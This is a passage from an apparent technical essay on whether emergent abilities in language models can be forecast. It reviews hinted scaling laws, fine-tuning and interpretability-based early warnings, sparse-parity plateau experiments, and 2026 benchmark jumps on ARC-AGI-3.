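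Predictions are much more accurate once models have started to improve. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), a curve fitted to smaller models predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation, with an average error below 3 percentage points. The fit left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve. Neither result shows that anyone can predict when a flat score will start to rise.

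### Earlier warnings

Measuring very small success rates can reveal differences between models that a flat score hides. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a 2024 method that keeps sampling answers until one is right. In the ten-token example, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.3 needs about 170,000 attempts per success, and one with 0.5 needs about 1,000. Both would score zero on most tests, but the number of attempts distinguishes them. The method takes a lot of compute when successes are this rare, and more samples won't reveal a trend if the success rate doesn't change with scale.

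Fine-tuning offers another way to predict these jumps. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues trained small models further on the task. The jump then appeared in smaller models, and how far it moved depended on the amount of task data. By extrapolating back to zero task data, they could predict where the jump would occur in ordinary models with up to four times as much training computation. They don't know why this works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that pretraining would eventually have produced, or it might bring out an ability the model already has. They also caution that the method may fail for tasks that combine many skills.

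*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) presents the longest-range forecasts so far. It makes each problem easier by a controlled amount. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third lets a stronger model that has seen the solution influence the choice of each token. With enough help, even models that score near zero on the original problems get some right.

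They found that more help has much the same effect as a larger model. In their formula, accuracy is an S-shaped function of

β₁C + β₂H + β₃,

where C is the logarithm of training computation, H is the amount of help, and the β's are fitted constants. Extra parameters set the lowest and highest possible scores. The researchers fit this formula to small models at many levels of help, then set H to zero and C to the size of the large model.

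The main test used Delphi, a series of language models trained with the same recipe at 12 levels of computation. Without hints, all the models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations scored between 0.5 and 2 percent on GSM8K. Fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 operations, the formula predicted the score of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times as many, to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9 percent. An ordinary S-shaped curve fitted to the same models' scores without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models with up to 10^22 operations only reduced that error to 12 points.

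The advantage was larger on some other tests. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score near 100 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12 percent. Two scores near zero barely constrain the curve. The average forecast from the two methods that show the model part of the solution was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks in the study, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points without them.

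These forecasts still have weaknesses. When van Adrichem and colleagues used only the original Delphi runs, most of them with one seed per level of computation, the average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points, which fits the evidence that single runs can be misleading. The method also needs a correct worked solution for every problem. Delphi is the only one of the five model families that its developers built specifically to study scaling, with the same data recipe throughout.

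The GSM8K result nevertheless weakens the case for an unpredictable threshold on that benchmark. The small models' hinted scores rose steadily with size. If success depended on a search that none of these models had completed, we might expect the scores to be about the same at every size below the threshold. A hinted score partly measures how well a model follows someone else's solution, so the evidence isn't conclusive. But it would be surprising if that skill alone gave accurate forecasts over a thousandfold range of computation.

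Researchers can also look inside the model for signs of a coming jump. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers with identical settings and recorded when each formed an attention head that tracks the previous token. The induction-head circuit, which lets a model continue repeated patterns, requires such a head first, so the head's timing gave an early sign of when that ability would appear. The rank correlation between the two times was 0.977, and the warning typically came 975 steps ahead, or about 15 percent of training.

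This method works only for abilities whose internal parts are already known, and even then it can fail. In an artificial language where tracking the previous token was useful for its own sake, the simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which Howe had blocked the final ability. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. The work is a single-author preprint, and nobody has yet tried the method on a large model.

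### What a computational threshold would predict

Evidence from random seeds, loss thresholds and sudden jumps in token probability is consistent with a search problem but doesn't establish one. A computational threshold would imply two more specific predictions.

First, the length of the plateau depends on the structure of the task. In sparse parity, each extra secret bit multiplies the number of examples a network needs by about d, although the answer is still a single bit. All-or-nothing scoring does not explain this. If it caused the plateau, longer answers would lower the score, but accuracy on each token would still improve from the start.

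The other prediction is that scores from below the threshold are almost useless for predicting where it lies. A network that has not found the secret bits gets half of the answers right, whether it needs twice as much data or a thousand times as much. A finer score wouldn't help, because the probabilities the network assigns to its answers are uninformative too. Under the scoring explanation, by contrast, a fine enough score will show that a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.5 is closer to success than one at 0.3.

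This prediction applies only to the model's outputs. When a network learns sparse parity, for example, its weights show progress while its error is still flat. Howe's early warnings are therefore compatible with a search phase. Accurate forecasts made from outputs alone, such as those for GSM8K, are harder to reconcile with a search phase.

Variation between random seeds doesn't rule out a threshold, since runs on phase retrieval also give mixed results near the training threshold. For an artificial task, researchers can use finite-size scaling to check whether the range of mixed results narrows as the dimension d grows, but it isn't clear what d would be for an ability such as answering exam questions.

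### The closest test so far

Baherwani and colleagues came closest to testing the first prediction. They took the Pythia checkpoints immediately before and after a jump and copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one, leaving everything else unchanged. This gave the earlier model most of the later model's ability. The bottleneck in these simple tasks was therefore learning where to attend, as in the artificial sum task that Gopalani and Hu studied.

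To find out what makes a pattern hard to learn, they used artificial data. In one task, the input is a row of random bits, and each output is the XOR of a fixed set of those bits. A one-layer transformer learned the outputs one at a time, with a sudden drop in loss for each. With 8 input bits, it could learn sets of any size. With 16, sets that contained about half of the bits were the hardest to learn. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each set contained a single bit or all of them.

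This is roughly what one would expect from the SQ bounds, since the number of possible sets is largest when they contain half of the bits. There are 12,870 sets of 8 bits out of 16, and about 601 million sets of 16 out of 32. But Gaussian elimination solves noise-free XOR easily, and could find all the sets from about 40 examples even with 32 bits. Another network, the MLP-Mixer, learned the 16-bit task about ten times faster than the transformer. The plateau is therefore a training threshold for one architecture, and these data contain no hard phase.

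The second task used rows of colored cells in which each cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its two neighbors. The plateau grew with row length, although the rule was no more complicated. With 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Pushing the model's attention toward the three relevant cells shortened the plateau to about 100 steps, regardless of row length. The number of rules and colors hardly affected the plateau, so its length depended mainly on how hard the right positions were to find.

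For artificial tasks, there is good evidence that the plateau depends on the structure of the task. Baherwani and colleagues did not show this for the Pythia models, because nobody knows the correct attention pattern for ordinary text or can vary it. Their language tasks were also simple, and the models had fewer than a billion parameters. The formula for the timing of induction heads is the closest result for ordinary text, but it relates the delay to batch and context size and does not explain the task's difficulty.

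Nobody appears to have shown both predictions for any ability that a language model learned from natural text. To test them, researchers could use questions that require a model to combine two, three or four facts, while keeping the length of the answers and the frequency of the facts in the training text the same. They would measure the loss on the right answer at many checkpoints and with several seeds. If each additional fact multiplied the length of the plateau by a similar factor, and hinted scores couldn't be used to predict when it would end, the jump would look like a computational threshold. To argue for a hard phase as well, they would have to show that efficient methods of quite different kinds also fail on the same text.

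### The benchmark record of 2026

Recent benchmark results include jumps as large as any in the 2022 paper. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player must work out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score by a leading model when the test was released in March 2026 was 0.50 percent, a figure the foundation later corrected to that value. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles.

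Over a longer period, progress on many benchmarks combined has been much steadier. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. Scores on one test can rise suddenly while overall progress stays steady, just as a model can gain a skill abruptly while its total loss falls smoothly.

The ARC-AGI-3 scores don't require a threshold either. Suppose a model's underlying ability rises at a constant rate and its score is an S-shaped (logistic) function of that ability. A curve through the March and September scores then rises from 0.5 to about 8 percent in the first half of that period and from 8 to 63 percent in the second. Depending on the exact starting date in March, it predicts 27 to 32 percent for late July, close to the actual 30.16 percent. With only three scores, many other curves would also fit, including some with a sudden change.

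The models also come from different companies and differ in their data, size, training and tools. The tools alone can make a large difference. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9 percent with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. To find out whether any of these gains came from crossing a threshold, researchers would need to test many checkpoints of one model with the same harness.
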